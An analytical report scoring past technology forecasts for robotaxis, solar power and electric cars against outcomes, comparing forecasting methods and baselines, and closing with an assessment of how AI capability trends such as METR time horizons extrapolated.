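Waymo intends to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, paid for partly with $5 billion that it recently borrowed, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). If Waymo met that target and kept doubling its fleet every six months until 2030, the 95% forecast would still have a log error of +4.3, far larger than any error in the forecasts of solar power or electric cars.

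BCG's forecast of a quarter of miles is also about to fail. Reaching it would take 12 doublings rather than 14, because a forecast four times lower is only two doublings closer.

### How the forecasts scored

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome by December 2026 | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbib and Seba, 2017 | Widespread approval in 2021 | Approval in some states and cities | Date error about +5 or more |
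| Arbib and Seba, 2017 | 95% of US passenger miles by 2030 | 0.005% | 14 doublings short |
| BCG, 2017 | 25% of US miles by 2030 | 0.005% | 12 doublings short |
| Musk, 2019 | Over 1 million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | About 1,300 | Date error more than +6 |
| ARK Invest, 2023 | Tesla launch between late 2023 and 2030 | 2025 with supervisors, 2026 without | Within the range |
| Brooks, 2018 | Service in 10 major US cities, no earlier than 2025 | Reached in 2026 | None |
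| Brooks, 2018 | Pick-up and drop-off anywhere in part of a major city, no earlier than 2032 | Reached by 2024 | Date error −8 |

ARK's forecast of Tesla's launch date did best among the optimists because it gave a range, and a launch in 2026 fell late within it. ARK's forecast of $11 trillion in revenue looks much worse. At the start of 2026 Waymo's revenue was running at about $350 million a year, and it would have to grow 31,000-fold, or double 15 times, to reach that figure. If Keeney meant the value of the companies instead, the gap is smaller, since Waymo was considering a share sale that would value it at around $100 billion.

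Brooks's record is good, but his method made it easier to be right. A "no earlier than" forecast fails only if the event happens before the stated date. Someone who said "no earlier than 2050" about every new technology would be right most of the time but would tell a planner very little.

His one clear miss was his forecast that a driverless taxi able to pick people up and drop them off anywhere within an area of a major city would arrive in 2032 at the earliest. In January 2025 he accepted that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date. He doesn't count it as a full miss because remote staff help the cars, and he applies the same objection to his forecast of a simpler service with fixed stops. But customers were promised a car with no human driver on board, and they got one. A scorer who lets him tighten the definition afterwards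 should let Arbib and Seba do the same.

Brooks was also too cautious about 2026. In January he thought Waymo had a good chance of growing from five American cities to ten, but it reached about 15. He wrote that Tesla was years from realistically deploying a taxi without a steering wheel, but by December its Cybercab was running in Austin and Dallas. His forecast that driverless taxis will not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028 will probably hold, although Waymo now needs a little over three times as many cities to get there, rather than the five times it would have needed from ten.

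Litman's main forecasts can't be scored yet. *Autonomous Vehicle Implementation Predictions* (Litman, 2026) predicts that half of new vehicles will be autonomous in 2045 at the earliest, and half of all vehicles in 2060. Litman bases this on how slowly earlier car technologies spread. He thinks phones and digital cameras are poor guides to the pace of adoption because cars are expensive, durable and heavily regulated. He accepts that adoption would be faster if people scrapped working cars, as Arbib and Seba predicted they would, but he doesn't expect this.

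He was right to doubt the early dates for robotaxis, but he has been slow to recognize progress. In April 2026 he still wrote that autonomous cars needed considerable progress before they could operate reliably in mixed urban traffic, although Waymo's cars were already driving in it every day.

The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous vehicles timeline and roadmap ahead* falls between the two camps, forecasting that large fleets will stay limited to selected cities for the next decade.

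### Does the clock start only at approval?

Arbib and Seba's defenders could argue that the 95% forecast hasn't failed, because it was conditional. Their report gives the deadline for robotaxis to reach 95% as "by 2030" in some places and as within ten years of widespread approval in others. Under the second deadline, the ten years have not begun if that approval has not happened yet.

Arbib and Seba predicted when robotaxis would be ready and approved, as well as what would happen afterwards. If they had predicted only what would follow approval, it would be unfair to blame them for a ban on a technology that worked. But they wrote that the start date depended on both "technological readiness and regulatory approval", and they chose 2021 after assessing both. Their 2030 figures for oil demand, car sales and the number of cars on the road all rely on that date, so a reader who planned around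 the report would have expected those changes by 2030.

The defence also depends on what counts as approval.

| What starts the clock | Year | Date error for the 2021 forecast | Deadline for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can ride in one metropolitan area | 2020 (Phoenix) | −1 | 2030 |
| Service in ten American cities | 2026 | +5 | 2036 |
| Approval of Level 5 cars, which never need human help | Not yet | At least +5 | Unknown |

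The last reading is closest to the report's wording, since the model assumes Level 5 cars, but it weakens the defence. The IEA says that Level 5 cars are "not currently in sight", so regulators have none to approve. Under this reading, the forecast period has not started because the technology isn't ready, yet Arbib and Seba had said they were assuming only existing technology.

Phoenix, where approval came early, is a better test of the conditional claim. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, and now has more than 500 cars there serving 350 square miles. If each car drives about 50,000 miles a year, Waymo's average, together they drive 25 million. About 5 million people live in the area, and if they travel as much as the average American, they cover around 60 billion miles a year. Robotaxis account for roughly 0.04% of travel there, six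 years after the service opened.

Arbib and Seba expected mainstream adoption between the third and eighth years, with the biggest cities ahead of the rest of the country. They also wrote that robotaxis would outcompete private cars "in all markets" as soon as they were available. Phoenix is only one area, and Waymo has chosen to put many of its new cars elsewhere. But nobody has stopped Waymo from running a much larger fleet in Phoenix, and robotaxis' share there would need to be hundreds of times higher to reach the 10% at which Arbib and Seba expected demand to take off.

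Arbib and Seba argued that if some governments refused approval, the disruption would happen elsewhere first and the governments that had refused would follow. So far, robotaxis have not displaced private cars on a large scale in any city, even where they have been legal for years.

### Sixteen cents a mile

Arbib and Seba expected fares to stay close to the cost of providing the ride, which they put at 16 cents a mile in 2021 and 10 cents by 2030. Actual fares are more than 20 times higher. Obi, a price comparison app, found in spring 2025 that the average Waymo ride in San Francisco cost $20.43, compared with $15.58 for Uber and $14.44 for Lyft. Waymo's rides in California now average a little over four miles, which suggests a fare of about $5 a mile.

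As a rough check, dividing Waymo's revenue of $350 million by 200 million miles gives $1.75 a mile, or about $3.40 for each mile with a passenger. The true figures must have been higher, because the revenue dates from the start of 2026, when Waymo was driving fewer miles.

We can't infer Waymo's costs from its fares. It has few cars and many customers, so it can charge more than it spends, but it may also be losing money on every ride. Passengers have to pay those fares, however, and a household that gave up its car to pay $5 a mile would spend several times more on travel. The predicted saving of $5,600 a year has not appeared.

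Data from California's regulator help explain where the cost model went wrong. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in the state in the third quarter of 2026, about two-thirds of its total. The cars had no passenger for 47.9% of those California miles. Arbib and Seba treated empty trips mainly as a rural problem. The table adds empty miles to the model's costs, in cents per mile with a passenger.

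| Miles without a passenger | Central case | Everything goes badly |
|---|---|---|
| None, as in the model | 16 | 25 |
| 41%, as in the second quarter of 2026 | 27 | 42 |
| 48%, as in the third quarter | 31 | 47 |

If a robotaxi drove as many empty miles as Waymo's do now but met every other assumption, it would be only about 3 cents a mile cheaper than a paid-off car, at 34 cents. If everything went badly, it would cost more than the car.

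The problem may be smaller than it looks from the latest quarter. The share of miles with a passenger had risen from 45% to about 58% as the service matured, then fell to 52%. Hubbard suggests that Waymo may have added cars faster than customers, prepared to enter new areas, or spread its cars badly after the freeway pause, but these explanations can't be told apart from the data.

The 4,000 cars also drive 200 million miles a year, or 50,000 each, which is half the 100,000 that Arbib and Seba assumed. About 26,000 of each car's miles carry a passenger, compared with 11,300 for a typical private car. At 50,000 miles a year, a car takes ten years to reach the 500,000 miles over which the model spreads the car's price, and it may be obsolete before then.

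This affects the adoption forecast as well as the cost forecast. At 26,000 useful miles per car, and even with two passengers on every ride, the United States would need about 110 million robotaxis to carry the traffic predicted for 2030, compared with 26 million in the forecast. Americans buy roughly 15 million new cars a year, so companies could not supply 110 million robotaxis by 2030 even if regulators approved them all immediately.

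Remote staff, whom the model also left out, handled 161,824 stops in California in the third quarter, or about four for every 100 rides. If each stop took five minutes of a worker's time at $30 an hour, remote help would add only 10 cents to a ride. But Waymo also has to pay people to wait for calls, clean and charge the cars, and rescue cars that get stuck. Brooks describes an app through which Waymo pays gig workers around $20 for jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open.

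Costs were far above the forecast, but they cannot explain why robotaxis started late. People buy half a million rides a week at prices above Uber's. If the software had been ready in 2021, a company could have sold rides that year at today's fares. High costs matter more for the next stage, when robotaxis have to attract people who own cars. Litman expects driverless taxis to cost less than human-driven ones but more than driving your own car. He is right so far that they cost more than driving your own car, but they were not yet cheaper than ride-hailing in San Francisco when Obi compared prices.

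### Why software took so long

Rare situations are a much bigger problem for a fleet than for a person. An average American driver will encounter a once-in-a-million-miles event about once in 80 years, while Waymo's fleet would encounter it about four times a week. A car that handles 99.9% of its trips well can impress investors in a demonstration and still be unfit to carry the public without a driver.

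Waymo grew slowly until it had a product to sell. It took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles on public roads, reaching that total by January 2020. The next 10 million took about a year, and it now drives that distance in 18 days. Its expansion to new cities also sped up, from three cities at the end of 2024 to five at the end of 2025 and about 15 by September 2026.

The remaining failures are mostly of the same kind. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a stop sign, but sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm. They passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, the requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked junctions. Brooks also describes a Waymo that repeatedly tried to squeeze past a delivery truck outside his house that had a long load hanging out of the back.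 He stood in front of the car until it backed away. A human driver would have seen the problem immediately and turned round.

Brooks believed that cars needed remote help every few miles. The California figures imply one stop about every 200 miles, although they may not include questions that staff answer while the car keeps moving. Even at that rate, the technology falls well short of the Level 5 car that Arbib and Seba assumed.

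Their forecast that driverless cars would be five times safer than human drivers by 2020 was about right on the size of the improvement but years too early. According to Fortune, Waymo's own analysis of driving through June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, or between five and six times fewer.

Tesla provides the best evidence that capability was an obstacle before permission was. Texas restricts driverless cars less than most states do, and Tesla could build cars cheaply and in large numbers, so neither regulation nor cost explains why it kept supervisors in its Austin cars for about a year. Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, reported only in August 2026 that the fleet seemed to be operating without them. Technology determined the level of autonomy in Austin, whereas Arbib and Seba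 had assumed that regulation would.

### What regulators did

Cruise is the strongest case for blaming regulators. This General Motors subsidiary was the first company to run a regular driverless service in central San Francisco. In October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits that month. General Motors stopped the service everywhere, and in December 2024 it closed the business.

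All three explanations apply to Cruise, but at different times. The software failed in a rare situation because it did not recognize that a person was under the car. Regulators then withdrew permission, partly because Cruise had not been open with them about what happened. More than a year later, General Motors decided to give up for good because of the cost. It had spent more than $10 billion and said that expanding the service would take too much time and too many resources in a competitive market.

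Waymo continued to operate after authorities ordered another company's robotaxis off the streets of the same city. Both companies had the same regulators, so if the rules themselves had been the obstacle, they should have stopped Waymo too. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) drew a broader lesson, describing sceptics as vindicated after robotaxis were removed for causing traffic jams, getting in the way of emergency services and injuring bystanders.

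Permission still matters. Most of Tesla's robotaxis are in Texas and Florida, where restrictions are looser, and Waymo has had to wait for approval to expand in California. The November freeway ban made some trips slower or impossible. A company that needs permission from each state will grow more slowly than one that sells phones. Regulators can also be wrong. If Waymo's cars really cause over 80% fewer injury crashes, each month of unnecessary delay leads to preventable injuries.

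Regulation explains more about where robotaxis run than about why they were so late. Several states had allowed driverless cars for years before any company could offer a large service in them. When regulators intervened, they were usually responding to a software failure, so treating their decisions as a separate cause of delay would count the same problem twice.

California's latest approval should show what limits Waymo now. In mid-August 2026, the state allowed Waymo to expand from five counties to 18, including Sacramento and San Diego. Its weekly rides in September were only 8% above their April peak, but the new areas had barely opened by then. If permission was the main limit, rides should rise quickly during 2027. If the share of miles driven without passengers rises instead, Waymo has more cars and territory than its customers need at current prices, and cost has become the main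 obstacle.

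## Which methods did better across all three technologies

No method did well on every kind of prediction. Forecasters who extended cost trends were mostly right about the cost of solar panels and batteries, but their forecasts of electric car sales were two to three times too high. Those who started from government policies or companies' plans usually underestimated solar power and electric cars. Almost everyone expected too much from robotaxis too soon.

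### Five methods and two simple rules

The table shows roughly how large each method's errors were. "2 times too high" means the forecast was double the outcome. The last two rows are baselines, which add either the same amount or the same percentage each year.

| Method | Unit cost | Adoption | First working robotaxi service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost extrapolation | Panels and batteries: from about right to 1.6 times too low. Whole cars: about 2 times too low | Cars: 2 to 3.4 times too high | Cost curves give no date. ARK's seven-year range for Tesla contained the launch |
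| S-curve replacement | Robotaxi mile: about 2 times too low from empty miles alone | US electric share: 10 times too high. Robotaxi share: 14 doublings short | 5 years or more too early, or a year too late if one city counts |
| Policy scenarios | Solar: too high, by up to 4 times in similar energy models | Solar: 2 to 4 times too low. Cars: slightly too low | No date |
| Market models | Batteries: 13% too low | Solar: up to 4 times too low. Cars: 1.2 to 1.8 times too low. Robotaxis: far too high | No date |
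| One-year-ahead estimates | Batteries: 10% too low | Solar and cars: 1.1 to 1.7 times too low | 6 years too early (Tesla) |
| *Constant yearly additions* | – | Solar: 2.3 times too low. Cars: from about right to 2.3 times too low | Never |
| *Constant percentage growth* | Same as cost extrapolation over time | Solar: 2.1 times too high. Cars: from 10% too low to 1.7 times too high | Never |

For solar power and electric cars, whether forecasts were too high or too low depended largely on the method. Forecasts from market models were too low for both technologies but far too high for robotaxis. The analysts using these models had no past robotaxi sales to work from, so they probably had to rely on the same hopes for the software as everyone else.

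The one-year-ahead estimates of adoption were more accurate than most longer forecasts, but missing by a factor of 1.7 in a single year is still a large error.

### Could a simple rule have done better?

Comparing a method fairly with a baseline requires enough earlier data to apply the baseline from the same starting point. The next table shows one such comparison for each method, using log errors. For battery prices, the baselines are no change and a repeat of the previous year's percentage fall.

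| Method | Forecast | Its error | Constant yearly additions | Constant percentage growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost extrapolation | ARK, battery-electric sales in 2024 | +1.21 | −0.83 | −0.10 |
| S-curve replacement | RethinkX, oil demand in 2025 | −0.23 | +0.07 | +0.08 |
| Policy scenario | IEA in 2018, solar capacity in 2025 | about −0.85 | −0.85 | +0.76 |
| Market model | Wood Mackenzie in 2019, solar additions in 2024 | −1.46 | −1.69 | +0.84 |
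| One-year-ahead estimate | BloombergNEF, battery price in 2026 | −0.11 | −0.08 | −0.14 |

None of the five forecasts beat both baselines. ARK and RethinkX did worse than both, although RethinkX's error depends on drawing a straight line between its figures for 2020 and 2030. Wood Mackenzie beat only the constant-additions baseline, and BloombergNEF beat only the baseline of a constant percentage fall. One forecast per method is too few to rank the methods, but the results do show that an elaborate model can add little accuracy over a simple baseline.

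The baselines were also unreliable. Each was almost right for car sales in one period and far off in another. A forecaster could have used the two as the ends of a range. The outcome fell inside that range for solar capacity in 2025, solar additions in 2024 and car sales in 2025, and was 10% above the top of the range for car sales in 2024. The geometric mean of the two baselines was within a factor of 1.6 of the outcome in all four cases. This rule comes from looking at the results afterwards, and the two solar tests overlap, so it needs testing on other technologies.

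Neither baseline helps with robotaxis. As Libby notes, no robotaxi service was operating in 2017, and given a history of zeros, both rules forecast zero for ever. That forecast has been wrong since Waymo opened its Phoenix service in 2020, but zero is still far closer than 95% to robotaxis' actual share of American travel.

### Is cost easier to predict than adoption?

The results suggest that extrapolation works well for the unit cost of products already in mass production, less well for adoption, and badly for the date when a new capability becomes reliable.

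The difference between cost and adoption is partly a matter of measurement. Costs usually change more slowly than sales, so a forecast that is a few years out has a smaller log error for cost. Dividing by the yearly rate of change converts the error into years:

error in years = size of log error ÷ size of yearly change in the logarithm

Extending the cost trend for solar modules gave a log error of −0.49 against a typical module in 2023, equivalent to about four years at a fall of 11.4% a year. Extending solar's old growth rate gave an error of +0.76 for capacity in 2025, or about three years at the actual growth of 28% a year. Measured in years, adoption was no harder to predict than cost. The log error matters more to someone setting a budget, who needs the price to be about right, while the error in years may matter more to someone deciding when to build a factory.

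Cost forecasts also failed when forecasters applied them to the wrong thing. ARK used a trend in battery cells to forecast the price of a whole car. RethinkX estimated the cost of a robotaxi mile before anyone had sold a robotaxi ride, so it had to assume how often the cars would be empty.

Even an accurate cost forecast can lead to a bad forecast of adoption. Dan Luu, a software engineer who graded the predictions of well-known futurists, gives an example from Patrick Dixon's 1998 book *Futurewise*. Dixon was roughly right about how cheap phone lines would become, but concluded that homes would have a huge number of them by 2005. A household has little use for a tenth phone line, however cheap. Similarly, a drop in the cost of robotaxi rides doesn't show how many people would give up their cars.

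### Is a new capability harder still?

The evidence on new capabilities is weaker because it comes from robotaxis alone, and larger studies seem to contradict it. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found that forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate than forecasts about other technologies, but its data did not explain why.

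*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) offers an explanation. Albright judged about 80% of forecasts from 1967 on computers and communication correct, compared with under about 50% in every other field. Computers were already improving and getting cheaper at a steady rate then, so forecasters had a trend to extend. In 2017 nobody had a comparable data series for driving ability.

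Scores also depend on how success is defined. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) asked ten senior US Army scientists to judge 81 predictions from the 1990s about technology in 2020. The average score was 76%, with 87% for information technologies and 65% for physical ones such as weapons and vehicles. But a prediction counted as fully true if any advanced country had a system that had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in use even experimentally. By that standard, Arbib and Seba's start date of 2021 was right, because Waymo was already selling driverless rides in Phoenix.

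Forecasters may therefore be fairly good at predicting that a machine will exist and much worse at predicting when companies can rely on it everywhere. In a related finding, Fye and colleagues reported that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Experts correctly predicted that robotaxis would come, but they had no trend in the data to help them predict the date.

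### Forecasters who mark their own work

RethinkX presents its record as consistently accurate. Its ten-year review of Seba's 2014 book covers only "predictions that Tony got right", and its eight-year review of the 2017 transport report leaves out the 2021 start date and the 95% figure. Another RethinkX page, headed "We were right!", covers batteries, electric cars and precision fermentation (making food proteins with microbes) but lists no robotaxi forecast.

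Some of the evidence on that page is weak. To support Seba's battery forecast, RethinkX cites announcements by two Chinese manufacturers that the average pack price of $139 would halve in 2024, but it fell by 17%. For precision fermentation, RethinkX points out that scientists and companies now widely use the term, which it coined in 2019, but the term's popularity doesn't show how much protein anyone makes this way.

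RethinkX also writes in the ten-year review that regulations and lobbyists cannot stop a disruption and can only postpone it "a bit". This claim is almost impossible to disprove because it sets no limit on the delay, so a late disruption still counts as a success.

A list of successes can make a poor forecaster look good. Luu points out that someone with a 4% success rate who makes 500 predictions will have 20 correct ones to show. He found that better forecasters tended to examine their mistakes. For example, the programmer Steve Yegge made nine predictions in 2004 that Luu could grade. Yegge thought readers of Luu's review had scored him too generously.

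Some of RethinkX's forecasts were right. Battery prices, for example, fell about as Seba expected. But readers can't tell from RethinkX's own reviews how often it is right. To estimate that, they would need to go back to the original reports and count every headline forecast.

### Money and politics

Most of the forecasters also had interests that could have affected their figures:

- **ARK Invest** held a large stake in Tesla while forecasting huge sales of electric cars and robotaxi rides. Its forecasts of electric car sales were all too high, which is the direction that favoured its holdings.
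- **Banks** sell research to clients. Outsiders often learn about a bank's forecasts only from the press, so they may never hear about the ones that failed.
- **The IEA** answers to governments, some of which have strong views about oil and gas, as the American pressure over its current policies scenario showed.

These interests don't explain the pattern of errors very well, and the choice of method seems to have mattered more than who paid for the work. If political pressure had caused the IEA's low solar forecasts, market researchers without the same funders should have done better, but Wood Mackenzie and BloombergNEF were also far too low in 2019. RethinkX, which calls itself independent, made the largest errors of all.

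More generally, forecasters gain little from being accurate. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019) found that many past long-range forecasting exercises seemed to have no concrete plan for anyone to check the results. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody involved in the best-known exercises ever went back to check. The IEA and ARK replace their forecasts regularly, and each new edition draws attention away from the previous one.

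### Three linked technologies

Solar power, electric cars and robotaxis are a small sample and are not independent of one another. Cheap batteries make electric cars possible and help solar power meet evening demand. The robotaxis in RethinkX's and ARK's forecasts are electric cars too. Chinese manufacturers drove down the cost of both panels and batteries, so if China had invested less, the cost forecasts for both would probably have looked worse.

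The choice of technologies also favours the optimists. According to Libby, people still presented hydrogen cars as a reasonable possibility in 2017. The best-selling model, the Toyota Mirai, sold only about 22,000 in a decade. Including several technologies like this would add more forecasts that were far too high.

### How other forecasters have done

Larger studies give some idea of what to expect. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* describes how Arb Research scored predictions from the nonfiction of three science fiction writers. Most of the predictions were about events at least 30 years away. Fye and colleagues drew on a US Defense Department project that checked 310 forecasts at first and 1,055 after an extension in 2012, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Mullins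 then checked forecasts made at least ten years in advance, on subjects from population to energy, in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018).

| Study | Group | Forecasts judged | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Isaac Asimov | 52 | 44% |
| Karnofsky | Arthur C. Clarke | 277 | 47% |
| Karnofsky | Robert Heinlein | 60 | 32% |
| Fye and colleagues | Up to 10 years ahead | 310, later 1,055, for all horizons | 38–39% |
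| Fye and colleagues | 11 years or more ahead | (as above) | 14% |
| Mullins | Quantitative trends | 80 | 48% |
| Mullins | Qualitative trends | 37 | 41% |
| Mullins | Models | 109 | 38% |
| Mullins | Scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Mullins | Expert opinion | 61 | 16% |

The rates for Fye and colleagues come from Kott and Perconti's account of the study. Like Mullins, Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as correct if the predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast period, so a ten-year forecast could be three years early or late. Under this rule, Seba's 2010 projection of $100 batteries by 2028 could be off by about five years in either direction, but Arbib and Seba's 2017 prediction for 2021 could be off by only about one.

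The ranking of methods in Mullins's results broadly matches the record on solar costs, where extending the trend beat the elaborate models. Quantitative trends did significantly better than scenarios and expert opinion, but their lead over models could be due to chance. The subject and quality of each document may also explain much of the differences between methods. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single RAND report of 1964. The quantitative trends came from three documents with very different success rates: 68% for a NASA study of space, 43% for a United Nations study of urban population and 20% for one on agriculture.

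Mullins also concluded that every method beat an uninformed guess, which she estimated would be right 21% of the time. The data don't support this for expert opinion, which was right less than 21% of the time. Her test could show only that the experts were not clearly worse than guessing. Muehlhauser, whose organization commissioned the study, did not find her model of a random guess convincing.

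Fye and colleagues found that accuracy dropped sharply for forecasts more than ten years ahead, while Mullins found success rates of 33 to 36% whether forecasts were for 10 years ahead or more than 20. Muehlhauser's organization chose the documents for Mullins's study partly for their analytical rigour, which may explain why its long-range forecasts did better. The study's scoring rule also allows longer forecasts to miss by more years, so similar success rates don't mean that the long-range forecasts came equally close.

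### The grader matters too

The success rate of Ray Kurzweil, a futurist known for extending exponential trends, depends heavily on who grades his predictions. A widely repeated claim puts his accuracy at 86%, based on 127 correct or "essentially correct" predictions out of 147. Luu checked the Wikipedia list behind that claim and put the figure at 7%. Karnofsky cites two other assessments of predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. His predictions for 2009 were rated true or weakly true about as often as false or weakly false. Among his predictions for 2019, the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one.

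Luu counts a prediction as correct only if it came true as written, and he objects to Karnofsky counting "weakly true" ones as successes. He gave two other futurists similarly low scores, 10% for Dixon and 3% for the physicist Michio Kaku. He blames their reliance on a few big ideas, such as endless exponential growth, and their shallow knowledge of the subjects. He had to choose better forecasters for comparison from memory, which makes it easier to pick people who happened to be right. Yegge's 50% comes from only nine predictions.

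Karnofsky concludes that the science fiction writers did about as well as a reasonably thoughtful person might. He leaves ambiguous predictions out of the percentages, and counting them as failures would lower Asimov's score from 44% to 35%. Karnofsky was arguing that people should take forecasts about advanced AI seriously, and a respectable record for past futurists helped his case. But the writers made these predictions casually, and Asimov got some difficult ones right. In 1964 he predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and that people would read documents on their phone screens.

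The solar, car and robotaxi forecasts avoid several of the problems that Muehlhauser found in older exercises. Most give a quantity and a year, public data exist to check them, and a scorer can often calculate a baseline. But few forecasters said how confident they were. We also can't isolate the effect of method, because forecasters chose their own questions. RethinkX predicted the collapse of private car ownership, while BloombergNEF mostly predicted sales of products that people were already buying. Part of the difference in their scores comes from how hard their questions were.

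## Do AI capability trends extrapolate as solar costs did?

Records of the price per watt of solar panels go back to the 1970s, and people who extended that trend made fairly accurate forecasts. AI has no series as long or as simple, but three quantities come close: the computing power that companies use to train a model, the price of a given level of performance, and the length of task a model can complete. All three have changed much faster than solar costs did, so a small error in the estimated trend quickly becomes a large error in the forecast.

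### Three series that resemble a cost curve

**Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate for language models is six times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. A model with one trillion parameters, trained on ten trillion tokens, would take about 6 × 10²⁵ operations.

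Compute has a clear unit, but it measures what companies put into a model rather than what the model can do. Outsiders also have to guess at most of the figures. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that by early 2026 no leading company had carried out a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. The group described the uncertainty as extremely wide.

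**The price of a given level of AI performance** is closer to a solar cost curve. Epoch AI, a research group, took leading models' scores on six benchmarks (standard tests) over three years and tracked what it later cost to match each score. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Solar module prices, falling 11.4% a year, take about 30 years to drop that much.

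How fast prices fall depends heavily on which score the forecaster picks. Epoch AI's estimates range from a 9-fold to a 900-fold fall each year. A task that costs $10 today would cost about 12 cents in two years at the slowest rate and about a thousandth of a cent at the fastest. The fastest falls were the most recent, and Epoch AI warned that they might not last.

Other ways of measuring the price show slower declines. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, or roughly threefold a year. In the cheapest tier of models, prices took 1.1 years to halve. These declines are probably slower partly because the models in each tier keep improving, whereas Epoch AI holds performance fixed.

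Price per token can also mislead, because newer models often write long chains of reasoning before answering. If tokens become 40 times cheaper but each answer uses ten times as many, answers become only four times cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test, but only 3.2-fold on a harder one.

**The time horizon** is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR, a research non-profit in California, introduced it in March 2025. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, measured it in three steps:

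1. They timed skilled people on most of 170 tasks, nearly all to do with software, and estimated the rest. The tasks take people anywhere from one second to 30 hours. Picking out the right file takes a few seconds, for example, and speeding up a financial program takes eight hours.
2. They had each AI model attempt each task about eight times.
3. They fitted a curve to the results and found the task length at which the model should succeed half the time.

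The curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^β)

The number β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. A fivefold gap makes β about 0.86. A model with a two-hour 50% horizon would then have an 89% chance of completing a ten-minute task and a 23% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

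A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds in about half its attempts at tasks that take a person two hours, and it usually finishes them several times faster than a person would. Its success rate varies widely between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always solved about a third of the tasks near that length, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

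### Scoring the seven-month trend

In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour, and it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Extending that trend gives:

horizon = 1 hour × 2^(months ÷ 7)

The formula gives about seven hours for November 2026, twenty months later. That month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours, 3.7 times the forecast.

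A faster trend was already visible in 2025. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 143 days among models released in 2024, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gave four months as a possible new doubling time. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated 135 days for that year. The table starts his trend from GPT-5's time horizon and the others from a horizon of one hour in March 2025.

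| Rule | Doubling time | Horizon in November 2026 | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | – | 1 hour | −3.30 |
| Long-run trend since 2019 | 7 months | 7 hours | −1.32 |
| Models released in 2024 | 4.7 months | 19 hours | −0.35 |
| Greenblatt's rate for 2025 | 4.4 months | 24 hours | −0.13 |
| METR's possible new rate | 4 months | 32 hours | +0.17 |
| Actual | 4.2 months on average | 27 hours | |

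The recent trend did much better than the long-run one. But the faster rate was estimated from only about a year of models, and a forecaster who always follows the latest year will sometimes be badly wrong. For solar capacity, extending the old growth rate gave a result twice the actual figure.

Kwa and colleagues gave a 95% range of 166 to 240 days for the long-run doubling time, which implies a horizon of 6 to 13 hours by November 2026. The actual horizon was twice the upper end of that forecast. The 95% range included uncertainty about how fast horizons had grown in the past, but not the chance that the rate would change.

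Kinniment and colleagues now put the doubling time at 3.6 months. At that rate, one hour would have grown to 47 hours in twenty months, so average growth over that period was slower. The shorter doubling time may come from faster recent progress, new tasks, or both.

The error is smaller when measured in time. The horizon grew about sevenfold a year, so a forecast that is 3.7 times too low is about eight months behind. The rule of adding 100 gigawatts of solar a year was only 2.3 times too low by 2025, but that put it more than three years behind.

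### The tasks changed as well

METR could not have measured a 27-hour horizon with its original tasks. Most of them took people eight hours or less, according to a METR progress report (2026), so there were few left that the best models failed. METR introduced a larger set in early 2026, but by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

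So the one-hour and 27-hour figures come from different tests. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. It found that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The long-run trend's log error would shrink to −0.48 if the true figure for November were 12 hours and grow to −2.15 if it were 62 hours, so the forecast was too low in both cases.

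Doubling times changed less, by under 10% in every version of the reanalysis. An error that doubles every model's horizon does not affect how fast horizons grow. But the growth rate is less protected from such errors when the tasks change partway through.

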